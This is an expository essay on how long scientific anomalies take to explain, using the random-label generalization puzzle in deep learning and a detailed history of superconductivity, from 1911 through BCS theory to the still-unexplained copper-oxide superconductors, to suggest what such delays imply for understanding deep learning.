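# How long scientific anomalies take to explain, and what this suggests for deep learning

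## What counts as an anomaly, an explanation and a lag

Deep learning is the method behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers have improved it largely by trial and error, and nobody can yet fully explain why it works as well as it does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that our understanding "remains primitive", and theory plays little part in daily practice. Some people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, worry that good explanations will come only after AI systems have become powerful enough to be dangerous. So it matters how long the explanations are likely to take. Deep learning itself offers little evidence about this, because its main puzzles are still open.

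Older sciences such as physics and biology offer more evidence, because they have long records of facts that resisted explanation, often with usable dates for both the discovery and the explanation. Deep learning researchers also model their work on these sciences. Simon and colleagues believe that a theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics", and they want it to become the physics of neural networks. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, to biology. If researchers hope the field will mature as physics and biology did, it is fair to ask how long those sciences took, though deep learning may turn out to be different.

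### A puzzle from deep learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In image recognition, the input is the pixels' colour values and the output is a label such as "cat" or "truck". Training usually begins with random parameters. A program repeatedly feeds the network labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Generalization is the network's success on examples not used in training. A model that does perfectly on its training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted. Statisticians traditionally expected any model with far more parameters than training examples to overfit.

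Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, reported an experiment that made this expectation hard to maintain. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, one network with about 1.65 million parameters correctly classified every training image and about 86% of the test images. The safeguards raised its test accuracy only to about 89%. The researchers then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network in the same way. It again reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

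The networks memorized random labels easily, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They could even fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

This is puzzling because statistical learning theory, the older account, ties generalization to limits on what a model can fit. If a learning procedure can choose only from a narrow range of functions, a function that does well on many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, and will probably do well on new examples too. There is no such assurance for a network that can fit any labelling. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the random labels also rule out the idea that training only ever reaches simple functions, whatever the network could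 express in principle. If that were so, training would have left a high error on the randomly labelled images, but the network fit them. The older theorems remain true, but they do not explain why the same procedure finds a function that generalizes when the labels are real.

### When the clock starts and stops

An anomaly is an observed fact that at least some researchers agree needs an explanation and does not yet have one. An explanation is an account that predicts the phenomenon, has survived tests and is accepted by most of the field. The lag is the time between recognizing the anomaly and explaining it.

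These definitions stay close to those in *Time Scales for Achieving Astronomical Consensus* (2008), by the astronomer Virginia Trimble. She dates a discovery to when at least a few people agree that they have observed something that requires an explanation, and she counts a problem as solved when most of the community has converged on an answer that still stands. By her first definition, supernovae were discovered in 1934, when Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky set them apart as a class, even though early hominins could have seen one more than two million years ago.

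Trimble remarks that both dates depend on something much like a vote. The majority can be wrong, as when astronomers largely agreed for a time that gamma-ray bursts came from old neutron stars in the Milky Way. So an explanation also has to pass tests, and even a well-supported end date is provisional.

Trimble's treatment of dark matter shows how much the lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Zwicky reported unseen matter in a cluster of galaxies in 1933. Trimble prefers to start in 1961, when astronomers held a conference on why galaxies in clusters move so fast, and to stop in 1974, when two short papers probably made dark matter the dominant opinion. Her dates give a lag of 13 years, while starting with Zwicky gives 41. Astronomers who would rather change the law of gravity will say the anomaly is still unexplained, and so will anyone who asks what dark matter is made of, since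 the majority in 1974 agreed only that it exists.

The random-label puzzle also has two possible start dates. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, quote a 1995 commentary in which the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit. In their view, Zhang and colleagues mainly popularized Breiman's question for a new generation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also describes the problem as long known, citing work from 1996 and 2014, and credits the 2016 experiment with setting off a large research effort. At the end of 2026, the anomaly is therefore either about 31 or about ten years old. The mid-1990s is the better start date if it is enough for a few people to agree that something is an anomaly, but 2016 is more useful for measuring how long a field needs once it is seriously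 trying.

Researchers also disagree about whether the clock has stopped. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nobody ever needed to rethink generalization, because results that have existed for decades already cover the case. One of them is an upper limit on the error of a trained model *h*:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

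Here *R(h)* is the expected error on new data, *R̂(h)* is the error on the *n* training examples, Δ is the range of possible errors, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. *P(h)* is the weight we assign to the model before seeing the data. No term measures how many other labellings the network could have fitted. If the weights favour models that compress into a small file, a network that fits its data and compresses well has a guarantee of low error on new data, however many parameters it has. A network that has memorized random labels should compress badly and so get no useful guarantee.

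Sterkenburg and colleagues object that limits of this kind are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the data. They hold that an explanatory gap remains until somebody explains why a preference for simple functions should work well on real photographs. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, either. Specialists were still arguing about the case in August 2026, so most of the field has not settled on an account, and the anomaly counts as open under the definition. If Wilson's view prevails, a future historian could reasonably write that the tools for the explanation existed before most people had noticed the problem.

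### Facts that become anomalies in retrospect

Some facts go unremarked for so long that it is hard to say when the anomaly began. Lightman and Gingerich (1992), in *When do anomalies begin?*, argue that scientists recognize certain anomalies only after somebody has explained them, and call this "retrorecognition". Scientists observe a fact that their framework (the basic theory their field uses to explain things) gives no reason for, but they ignore it or take it as given. They see that the old framework left something unexplained only after a new one supplies a reason.

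The best-known example is the fit between the coastlines of South America and Africa, which the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius noted in 1596, according to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*. Around 1800 the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt proposed that the lands on either side of the Atlantic had once been joined. Antonio Snider-Pellegrini added fossil evidence half a century later, and Osmond Fisher discussed a possible mechanism in 1881. Few scientists took any of this seriously. Geologists believed that land could move up and down but not sideways, which made the fit a coincidence that needed no explanation.

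In 1912 Alfred Wegener made a much more careful case for drifting continents, using geology and fossils as well as coastlines. His hypothesis stayed controversial for half a century. In the mid-1960s patterns of magnetism in the rocks of the ocean floor became convincing evidence for it. Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of large moving plates, followed in the late 1960s and supplied the mechanism that Wegener had lacked.

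If the end date is about 1968, the lag is some 370 years from Ortelius, 170 from Humboldt and 56 from Wegener. It is almost zero if measured from when most geologists came to regard the fit as a problem, because on Lightman and Gingerich's account they did so only once the framework had changed. Retrorecognition can thus distort a measured lag in either direction. Counting from the first observation can make the lag too long, by including centuries when hardly anyone was looking for an answer, and counting from when the whole field agrees there is a problem can make it too short. For the continents, Wegener's date of 1912 seems the most defensible start, since the matter was at least in open dispute from then on.

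The best evidence for retrorecognition comes from scientists who could describe how they changed their own minds. In the Big Bang model, the early universe's energy of expansion must have balanced gravity to about one part in 10<sup>59</sup>, but the model does not explain why. The physicist Robert Dicke raised the problem in 1969, but few cosmologists thought it serious until Alan Guth proposed in 1981 that a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion would produce the balance by itself. Charles Misner, a physicist at the University of Maryland, recalled that he was not convinced the problem was serious until then, and that the key point for him was having an explanation. Lightman and Gingerich accordingly list, among the causes of retrorecognition, a tendency to ignore problems that one has no idea how to solve.

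Lightman and Gingerich's older cases are less convincing. One is the equality of a body's inertial mass, which resists changes in its motion, and its gravitational mass, which determines the pull of gravity on it. They say physicists took this equality for granted until Einstein, but by their own account it perplexed Newton, who timed pendulums of gold, glass, salt and wheat to check it. Such anomalies are also hard to document, as they concede, because people seldom record that a fact seems unremarkable to them.

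Deep learning already has a similar case, called "double descent". As a network grows, its error on new data may fall, rise around the size at which it can just fit the training examples perfectly, and then fall a second time. Double descent became famous in 2019, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that others had seen such behaviour decades earlier. Researchers may well have recorded other facts about neural networks, in many experiments, that nobody yet thinks of as anomalies.

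### Base rates and missing cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases a forecaster chooses as comparable. A forecaster could compare the random-label puzzle with every anomaly in the history of physics, or only with those in which researchers already knew the rules governing the parts of the system. The two classes might give very different base rates, so the forecaster has to justify the choice.

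Many of the anomalies in any class will still be unexplained. These cases are censored, meaning that we know only that their lags exceed their present ages. Suppose scientists explained three of five anomalies after 10, 20 and 30 years, while the other two remain open after 40 and 60. The average lag of the explained ones is 20 years. Including the open ones at their present ages raises the average to 32 years, which is still too low because their lags are still growing. The median is safer here because it stays at 30 years whatever happens to the two open cases.

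Such arithmetic cannot correct for an unrepresentative list. People remember famous puzzles, which often became famous because they lasted. Trimble says she picked issues that were "controversial or wrongly decided for a long time", so her collection cannot show how long an ordinary astronomical anomaly lasts. Puzzles that are solved quickly soon stop looking like puzzles. Astronomers were surprised in 1949 to find that starlight becomes polarized as it passes through interstellar space, but they had candidate explanations within about three years. Trimble gives the episode a single sentence because there was little time for puzzlement.

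Both habits make the typical lag look longer than it was. Leaving out unsolved anomalies makes it look shorter, and this is easy to do by accident because they have no duration to enter in a table. Trimble, for example, gives no duration for supernovae as a whole, since astronomers were still working out how a collapsing star throws off its outer layers. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

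## Superconductivity, 1911 to 1957

Superconductivity is the complete loss of electrical resistance that certain metals show at very low temperatures. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957 with BCS theory, named for their initials. The 46-year lag is easier to date than most. Unlike much of the delay over the continents, it did not come from neglect, since Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg, Landau and Feynman all tried to explain superconductivity and failed.

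For the last 30 of those years, physicists knew the quantum mechanical rules that electrons and ions in a metal obey. Superconductivity is therefore a clear example of emergent behaviour, meaning large-scale behaviour that follows from known rules for the parts but is hard to derive from them.

### Sixteen years without the right framework

In 1911 physicists disagreed about what happens to a metal's electrical resistance near absolute zero. Resistance arises because the electrons carrying a current scatter off the ions, the charged atoms that form the metal's lattice. Lord Kelvin had argued in 1902 that extreme cold would stop the electrons from moving, so resistance would rise to infinity. Kamerlingh Onnes, who had liquefied helium in 1908, could reach temperatures low enough to test this. His measurements on platinum in December 1910 ruled out Kelvin's idea, and he came to expect the resistance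 of a very pure metal to fall to zero.

Physics Today (2010) reconstructs the next steps from Kamerlingh Onnes's notebooks. On 8 April 1911 his team cooled mercury to about 3 kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero), and he noted that its resistance was "practically zero". At first he took this as confirmation of his own model. The anomaly emerged by October, when the team found that the resistance jumped from too small to measure to a tenth of an ohm within 0.01 K, at 4.20 K, far more abruptly than his model allowed. Mercury mixed with other metals also lost its resistance, so purity turned out not to matter. In 1914 he started a current in a closed coil of lead and saw no perceptible decrease in an hour.

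Einstein's 1922 attempt to explain superconductivity shows how little theorists had to work with. He proposed that electrons in a superconductor pass from atom to atom along closed "conduction chains". Sauer's *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922* explains that Einstein doubted a chain could contain two elements, because electrons circling different kinds of atom should move at different speeds. If so, a current passing from one superconductor to another should meet resistance. Kamerlingh Onnes joined lead to tin and found no measurable resistance, and Einstein reported the refutation in a postscript to his paper. He was wrong to tie superconductivity to the chemistry of particular atoms, though he rightly insisted that the electrons must act together.

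Einstein admitted in the same paper that nobody yet knew the quantum mechanics of composite systems. In *Failed theories of superconductivity*, Schmalian (2010) considers the search for an explanation hopeless, in hindsight, before Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger formulated quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Bardeen held the same view. If quantum mechanics was usable by 1927, the first 16 years of the lag were spent waiting for it, and no amount of work on superconductivity itself would have helped much.

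### The right framework and an incomplete description

Quantum mechanics quickly solved other old problems about solids. In 1928 Heisenberg explained why iron can be magnetic. The quantum rules that keep electrons apart make their electrical repulsion depend on how their spins point, and in some materials the energy is lowest when neighbouring spins line up. In the same year Felix Bloch explained how electrons move through a crystal. Schmalian (2016), in *Superconductivity*, remarks that physicists essentially understood magnetism as soon as they had quantum mechanics, while superconductivity took another 30 years. According to Hoddeson, in *John Bardeen and the Theory of Superconductivity*, by 1933 Hans Bethe and Arnold Sommerfeld had reviewed the field and named superconductivity as the only problem about solids that quantum theory had not yet solved.

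The two problems looked alike, and this misled people. Around 1932 Bloch and Lev Landau independently modelled superconductivity on magnetism. Just as the spins in iron lower their energy by lining up, they suggested, the electrons in a superconductor might lower theirs by flowing, so that currents would arise spontaneously. Bloch then proved that this could not be right. Suppose the lowest-energy state of *N* electrons, each of mass *m*, had a total momentum *P*. Give every electron a tiny push *p* in the opposite direction. The interactions between the electrons do not change, but the kinetic energy changes by

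$$\Delta E = -\frac{Pp}{m} + \frac{Np^2}{2m}$$

For a small enough push, the first term is larger than the second, so the energy falls. The original state therefore did not have the lowest energy, and without a magnetic field the lowest-energy state must carry no current. Bloch also jokingly proposed a second theorem, that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved.

Theorists at the time were trying to explain the wrong property, because they took a superconductor to be merely a perfect conductor, a metal in which electrons stop scattering. When a magnetic field changes around a perfect conductor, it sets up currents that cancel the change inside, so a perfect conductor cooled in a magnetic field would keep that field inside it permanently. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor instead pushes the field out, whether or not the field was there before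 the metal was cooled, a behavior now called the Meissner effect.

The Meissner effect showed that a superconductor is not just a perfect conductor. It also showed that the superconducting state does not depend on the metal's history, so physicists could apply thermodynamics to it. Léon Brillouin had just proposed that superconducting currents were temporary but decayed too slowly to notice. In 1934 Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir gave strong evidence that superconductivity is a true equilibrium state, which ruled out his theory.

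The brothers Fritz and Heinz London turned the new fact into an equation in 1935. For frictionless electrons, the standard laws of electricity give the relation on the left below. The Londons replaced it with the one on the right:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\mathbf{B} + \frac{mc}{ne^2}\,\nabla\times\mathbf{j}\right) = 0 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathbf{B} + \frac{mc}{ne^2}\,\nabla\times\mathbf{j} = 0$$

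Here **j** is the current density, **B** is the magnetic field, *n* is the number of superconducting electrons per unit volume, *e* and *m* are the electron's charge and mass, and *c* is the speed of light. The symbol ∇× measures how strongly a quantity circulates around a point. The left-hand equation requires only that the sum in brackets stay constant over time, so any constant field can remain inside the metal. The right-hand equation requires the sum to be zero, so the field dies away inside the metal, typically within tens of nanometres of the surface.

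The London equation described superconductors well, but the Londons had chosen it to fit the experiment rather than deriving it from the behaviour of electrons. Fritz London suggested that a derivation would need the wave function, which describes the quantum state of all the electrons together, to be "rigid", meaning that it hardly changes in a magnetic field. He added that this could happen if a finite amount of energy separated the lowest state from all the others. He was right on both points, but it took another 22 years for anyone to show why.

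Even so, Bardeen said in a 1962 lecture, *Developments of concepts in superconductivity*, that most of those who had thought hard about the subject before 1933 never lost the feeling that infinite conductivity was the fundamental property. Heisenberg, for example, explicitly treated perfect conductivity as primary in 1947, when he proposed that the electrical repulsion between electrons makes some of them settle into fixed positions. He believed he had derived the London equation, but Schmalian points out that he tacitly assumed there was no magnetic field in the metal to begin with. A perfect conductor and a superconductor behave alike only in that case, so Heisenberg had not explained why a superconductor expels a field that is already inside it.

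### A better description and a clue to the cause

Two advances came in 1950. The first was a more powerful description by Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau. They represented the superconducting electrons by a single wave-like quantity that could vary from place to place, and wrote the energy of the metal as a sum of powers of this quantity. Landau had used the same kind of expansion in his failed theory of spontaneous currents, with the current in place of the wave. The new equations let physicists calculate what happens at the boundary between superconducting and normal regions, which they could not do with the London equation.

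Physicists clearly thought the anomaly was still open at this point, even though this theory and the one from 1935 both predicted phenomena correctly and have lasted. In a 1956 review, Bardeen wrote that nobody understood what the varying quantity represented physically. The field wanted an account that started from electrons and ions. That standard is reasonable, although one could fairly ask whether to date the explanation to this theory or even to 1935.

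The second advance was a clue to the cause. The American atomic bomb programme had made separated isotopes (samples of an element whose atoms differ only in mass) available. Groups at Rutgers University and the National Bureau of Standards cooled isotopes of mercury and found that the lighter ones became superconducting at slightly higher temperatures, with the transition temperature varying as one over the square root of the atomic mass. The difference was only about 1% for the masses available, but it was hard to reconcile with any theory in which the ions did not move. Since the ions' mass mattered, their motion had to matter too, so superconductivity had to involve vibrations of the lattice. Heisenberg's theory, which relied on repulsion between electrons alone, gave no such effect.

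Bernard Serin of the Rutgers group telephoned Bardeen with the result in May 1950, and Bardeen went back to a problem he had dropped nine years earlier. Herbert Fröhlich had already reached the same idea by theory, without knowing of the experiments. Both men published theories that year that accounted for the isotope effect but not for superconductivity.

### How the BCS theory works

The explanation that finally succeeded starts from an attraction between electrons. Electrons repel each other, but an electron moving through the lattice pulls the nearby positive ions slightly towards it. The ions are heavy and move back slowly, so a region of extra positive charge remains briefly after the electron has gone and attracts a second electron. Physicists describe this as an exchange of phonons, the smallest units of lattice vibration. The other electrons in the metal weaken the direct repulsion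 by screening it. Bardeen and David Pines calculated in the mid-1950s that the attraction can exceed the repulsion for electrons whose energies are close enough together.

Only a small fraction of a metal's electrons can take part in superconductivity. No two electrons may occupy the same quantum state, so in a cold metal they fill the available states from the bottom up to a sharp limit, the Fermi surface. Electrons deep below it have no empty states to move into, but those near it do. In 1956 Cooper asked what would happen to two electrons just above the surface if they attracted each other slightly.

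Cooper found that two electrons above a filled sea of electrons always form a bound pair, however weak the attraction between them, whereas in empty space a weak attraction would not hold two particles together. A simplified example in Cooper and Feldman (2009), *Bardeen-Cooper-Schrieffer theory*, shows why. In the example, the pair has *M* possible states, all with energy zero, and the attraction connects each state to every other with strength −*V*. The pair can occupy an even mixture of all these states, which has energy −(*M* − 1)*V*. In a metal each connection is tiny, but the total is not, because there are so many states of nearly equal energy near the Fermi surface. Cooper's calculation showed that the normal state of a metal is unstable whenever there is any net attraction between electrons.

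It did not yet give a theory of superconductivity, because a metal contains too many pairs to treat one by one. A pair is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. *Macroscopic Quantum Phenomena from Pairing in Superconductors* (Schrieffer, 1972) estimates that the centres of about a million other pairs lie inside the space that one pair occupies. This overlap shows why Max Robert Schafroth and his colleagues were wrong to propose in 1954 that pairs of electrons behave like separate molecules.

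In late January 1957, on the New York subway, Schrieffer, then a graduate student, found a way to describe all the pairs at once. He gave each pair of states with opposite momentum and spin some probability that both were full, and otherwise both were empty. He reasoned that with so many pairs, only the averages should matter. He then adjusted the probabilities to make the total energy as low as possible. The algebra took a few hours. The three sent a short paper to a journal on 15 February.

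The energy gap follows from this state. In a normal metal, an electron at the Fermi surface can absorb an arbitrarily small amount of energy. In a superconductor, the energy needed to create an excitation is

$$E = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \Delta^2}$$

where ε is the energy the electron would have in the normal metal, measured from the Fermi surface, and Δ is a quantity that depends on how strongly all the pairs are linked. Even when ε is zero, the excitation costs Δ. Breaking a pair creates two excitations and so costs at least 2Δ. A weak disturbance cannot supply this, so the wave function is rigid, as London had supposed, and the Meissner effect follows.

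The current persists for a related reason. All the pairs share the same momentum, and slowing one would mean giving up its binding energy. To stop the current, all the pairs would have to change momentum together, at least along some section of the wire, and a random fluctuation large enough to do this is extraordinarily rare. The early theorists had been looking for a way to switch scattering off, but individual excited electrons in a superconductor still scatter all the time without stopping the current.

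### Why approximation methods failed

The theory also gives the temperature *T*<sub>c</sub> below which a metal becomes superconducting:

$$kT_c \approx 1.13\,\hbar\omega\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N(0)V}\right)$$

The constant *k* converts temperature into energy, and ħω is the energy of the fastest lattice vibrations that matter (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ω is their frequency). *N(0)* is the number of electron states per unit of energy at the Fermi surface, and *V* is the strength of the net attraction. The product *N(0)V* is a pure number, usually well below one.

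For a metal with a Debye temperature, ħω/*k*, of 300 K and an *N(0)V* of 0.3, the exponential is e<sup>−3.33</sup>, or about 0.036, and *T*<sub>c</sub> is 1.13 × 300 × 0.036, or about 12 K. If *N(0)V* is 0.2 instead, *T*<sub>c</sub> drops to about 2.3 K. This small exponential factor explains why superconductivity appears only in extreme cold, although the vibrations that cause it have much larger energies. The formula also explains the isotope effect, because *T*<sub>c</sub> is proportional to ω, which varies as one over the square root of the ions' mass.

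The formula also explains why so many good physicists got nowhere. Their standard tool was perturbation theory, which starts from a problem already solved, here a normal metal without the attraction, and adds corrections in increasing powers of the small extra effect. Write *x* for *N(0)V* and suppose that such a series could reproduce the exponential:

$$e^{-1/x} = a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + \cdots$$

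As *x* shrinks towards zero, the left side goes to zero, so *a*<sub>0</sub> must be zero. If we divide both sides by *x* and let *x* shrink again, the left side still goes to zero, because e<sup>−1/x</sup> falls faster than any power of *x*, so *a*<sub>1</sub> must also be zero. Repeating this step shows that *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and all later coefficients are zero. The series therefore gives a transition temperature of exactly zero, however many terms it includes.

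Schafroth found in 1951 (the date given by Europhysics News, 1972) that perturbation theory could not produce the Meissner effect. Bardeen noted that this held however far one carried the expansion. Richard Feynman discovered the difficulty for himself when a very accurate perturbation calculation gave him no superconducting state, and he correctly concluded that perturbation theory could not give the answer. At a meeting in the autumn of 1956, he said he thought Fröhlich and Bardeen had the right model and that it only needed to be solved properly.

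Calculating the energies directly was no more promising. According to Schrieffer, the superconducting state is only about 10<sup>−8</sup> electronvolts per electron lower in energy than the normal one, while theorists could not calculate the energy of even the normal state to better than about one electronvolt, a hundred million times that difference. The three men avoided this problem by assuming that nearly everything was the same in both states and calculating only the part due to pairing. They worried that they might be leaving out something important, and only agreement with experiment could show that they weren't.

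BCS agreed very well with experiment. Just before the theory appeared, Michael Tinkham and Rolfe Glover had measured the energy needed to break a pair, and found about 3.5*kT*<sub>c</sub> for tin and 4.0*kT*<sub>c</sub> for lead. BCS gives 3.5*kT*<sub>c</sub>. Charles Hebel and Charles Slichter got a more surprising result when they measured how quickly the surrounding electrons cause atomic nuclei in aluminium to lose their magnetic alignment. The older picture, in which superconducting and normal electrons mix like two fluids, implied that this rate should fall as the metal cooled below its transition temperature. Instead, it more than doubled at first, as BCS predicts.

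Some specialists objected that the derivation of the Meissner effect was not rigorous. Bardeen recalled that the most sceptical were usually people who had long worked on their own theories. Philip Anderson and others soon repaired the derivation. Since an explanation needs the acceptance of most of the field, the end date might strictly be a few years after 1957, but that hardly changes the lag.

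Superconductors remained hard to predict after BCS. Bardeen said in 1962 that nobody had yet calculated the transition temperature of any material from first principles. The calculation is hard because the exponential turns a modest error in *N(0)V* into a large error in *T*<sub>c</sub>. By his Nobel lecture in 1972, theorists could do it for many of the simpler metals and alloys. The theory still does not explain every superconductor, and the best-known exceptions are the copper oxides discovered from 1986 onward.

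### Where the 30 years went

Historians disagree about what was missing after 1927. Hoddeson writes that both the tools and the evidence were inadequate in the early 1930s. Schmalian thinks that the main tools existed by then or soon would, and that the failure showed a need for new concepts. The sequence of events partly supports both views, but missing evidence probably explains the largest share of the delay.

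From 1927 to 1933 theorists worked on theories of perfect conduction, not knowing about the Meissner effect. From 1933 to 1950 they knew what to explain but had no firm clue to its cause until the isotope effect provided one. That effect would have been hard to find earlier because the separated isotopes came out of wartime work. Evidence for the energy gap also came mostly in the 1950s.

Hardly anyone worked on the problem in some of those 17 years, for reasons that had little to do with physics. The Nazi regime drove many scientists out of Germany from 1933, and Schmalian says the upheaval changed many researchers' priorities just when the Meissner effect should have spurred them on. The Second World War then took others away from the problem. Bardeen first tried to explain superconductivity around 1940, left for naval research in 1941, and afterwards worked on semiconductors, where he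 helped invent the transistor.

The lack of suitable methods mattered, but it was the main obstacle for only a short time. Quantum field theory, developed to describe particles and light, gave physicists ways to handle many interacting particles at once. Graduate students in theory were routinely learning it by 1950, but it had not been part of Bardeen's training, as Hoddeson (2002) notes in *Cracking the Riddle of Superconductivity*. In 1955 he telephoned the theorist Chen Ning Yang to ask for someone who knew it, and Yang recommended Cooper. Schrieffer took the form of his wave function from Sin-itiro Tomonaga's work on nuclear particles.

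Physicists spent the last few years before 1957 mainly looking for ideas. In his 1956 review, Bardeen wrote that a framework for an adequate theory existed but that "some radically new ideas are required". He was right, and physicists found them within about a year. Cooper's calculation, at least, needed little mathematics that a theorist in 1930 would not have known, but such a theorist had no reason to think that electrons in a metal attract one another.

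This division cannot be exact, because a missing fact and a missing idea are not always separate. Fröhlich identified the role of lattice vibrations without relying on the isotope effect, so a clever enough theorist might have needed less evidence. But Bardeen said in his Nobel lecture, *Electron-phonon interactions and superconductivity*, that it would have been very difficult to deduce the theory purely from the equations of quantum mechanics, and that even if someone had done so, nobody would have believed that such remarkable properties really occurred in nature.

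## Copper-oxide superconductors since 1986

Before 1986, many physicists thought BCS theory had largely settled the subject of superconductivity. That year, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, cooled a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen and saw its resistance begin to fall steeply at about 35 K. The record temperature for superconductivity had been 23 K since 1973. They had chosen oxides because they hoped to find an unusually strong interaction between electrons and the lattice, but most specialists now doubt that this interaction is the main cause of the material's superconductivity.

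Other groups soon found compounds with higher transition temperatures. In early 1987, teams under Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu reached 93 K by replacing lanthanum with yttrium. That is above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen (77 K), a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. A mercury compound reached about 134 K in 1993, and about 160 K under high pressure. More recently, according to Cold Facts, a University of Houston team compressed a cuprate and released the pressure in a way that let it keep a higher transition temperature.

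These materials, called cuprates, all contain flat sheets of copper and oxygen atoms. After 40 years, physicists have not agreed on what makes the electrons in cuprates pair up.

### Why lattice vibrations do not seem to be enough

In BCS theory, lattice vibrations bind the electrons, and the transition temperature depends exponentially on the strength of the attraction, *N(0)V*. With a Debye temperature of 400 K, the BCS formula gives a transition temperature of 134 K only if *N(0)V* is about 0.8. The formula holds only when *N(0)V* is small, and most calculations for the cuprates give a much weaker attraction from vibrations. APS's *Superconductivity Explained* describes the cuprates as superconducting at temperatures above what the BCS pairing mechanism "can easily explain".

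Some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct above 200 K under enormous pressure, and most physicists think vibrations are responsible, so a high transition temperature alone does not rule out vibrations in the cuprates. But the isotope effect, which in mercury had pointed Bardeen to vibrations, nearly vanishes in the cuprate compositions with the highest transition temperatures. Even so, Marvin Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, told APS that physicists understood the materials too poorly to exclude vibrations as the mechanism.

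### What physicists agree on

The electrons in copper-oxide superconductors, or cuprates, form pairs. In 1987 experimenters found that the magnetic flux through a cuprate ring comes in units of *h*/2*e*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the charge of one electron. The 2 means that each carrier has the charge of two electrons.

These pairs differ from those in mercury or lead. In the simplest BCS theory the energy gap Δ is the same for electrons moving in any direction, which physicists call s-wave pairing. In the cuprates it approximately follows

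$$\Delta(\mathbf{k}) = \frac{\Delta_0}{2}\left[\cos(k_x a) - \cos(k_y a)\right]$$

where *k*<sub>x</sub> and *k*<sub>y</sub> give the electron's momentum along the two directions of the copper-oxygen bonds, *a* is the distance between copper atoms, and Δ<sub>0</sub> is the largest value of the gap. The gap is −Δ<sub>0</sub> at (π/*a*, 0), +Δ<sub>0</sub> at (0, π/*a*), and zero along the diagonals. This is d-wave pairing.

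Physicists argued for years over whether the superconducting gap in cuprates was d-wave, because most instruments measure only the gap's size and not its sign. In 1994 Chang Tsuei, John Kirtley and colleagues at IBM built a ring from three cuprate crystals, oriented so that a d-wave gap would have to change sign an odd number of times around the ring. They detected the half quantum of magnetic flux that such a ring should produce spontaneously.

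Physicists also agree about the parent compounds from which chemists make these superconductors. These compounds have one electron per copper atom that could carry current, so the standard theory of solids predicts that they should be metals. They are instead Mott insulators, in which two electrons on the same atom repel each other so strongly that each electron stays where it is. The electrons' spins alternate up and down from one copper atom to the next, an arrangement called antiferromagnetism. Superconductivity appears after doping, when chemists change the composition to remove some electrons (hole doping) or add some (electron doping). Electron-doped cuprates superconduct over a narrower range of compositions and at lower temperatures than hole-doped ones, as SSRL's *Spectroscopic Signature of Electronic Pairing in the Normal State of Cuprate Superconductors* (2024) notes.

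### The Hubbard model

Theorists have had a simple equation for this situation since before the cuprates were discovered. The Hubbard model, from 1963, reduces the crystal to a grid of sites:

$$H = -t\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle,\sigma}\left(c^\dagger_{i\sigma}c_{j\sigma} + c^\dagger_{j\sigma}c_{i\sigma}\right) + U\sum_i n_{i\uparrow}n_{i\downarrow}$$

*H* is the total energy. *c*<sup>†</sup> adds an electron to a site and *c* removes one, so the first sum describes electrons of either spin σ hopping between neighbouring sites *i* and *j*. The value of *t* sets how readily they hop. The second sum adds an energy *U* for every site that holds two electrons, one spin up and one spin down. For the cuprates, *U* is roughly 8*t*.

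With two sites and two electrons, anyone can solve the model by hand. If the spins are parallel, neither electron can hop, because two electrons with the same spin cannot share a site, and the energy is zero. If the spins are opposite, one electron can briefly visit the other's site, which lowers the energy to

$$E = \frac{U - \sqrt{U^2 + 16t^2}}{2} \approx -\frac{4t^2}{U}$$

For *U* = 8*t* this is −0.47*t*, close to the approximate value of −0.5*t*. This effect, called superexchange, explains why neighbouring spins in the parent compounds alternate. In real cuprates its strength is about 0.13 electronvolts, equivalent to a temperature of about 1,500 K. This is more than the energy of any lattice vibration in the crystal, which is one reason many theorists look to magnetism for the cause of the pairing.

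Larger grids are much harder to solve. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold both, so *N* sites have 4<sup>*N*</sup> possible arrangements. A six-by-six grid has about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, too many for a computer to list. Physicists often use random sampling in such cases, but in the doped model the samples contribute positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel, so the computing time needed for a reliable answer grows exponentially as the grid gets larger or colder. Elliott Lieb and Fa-Yueh Wu solved the model exactly for a one-dimensional chain in 1968, but the two-dimensional grid used to model the cuprates has been much harder to solve.

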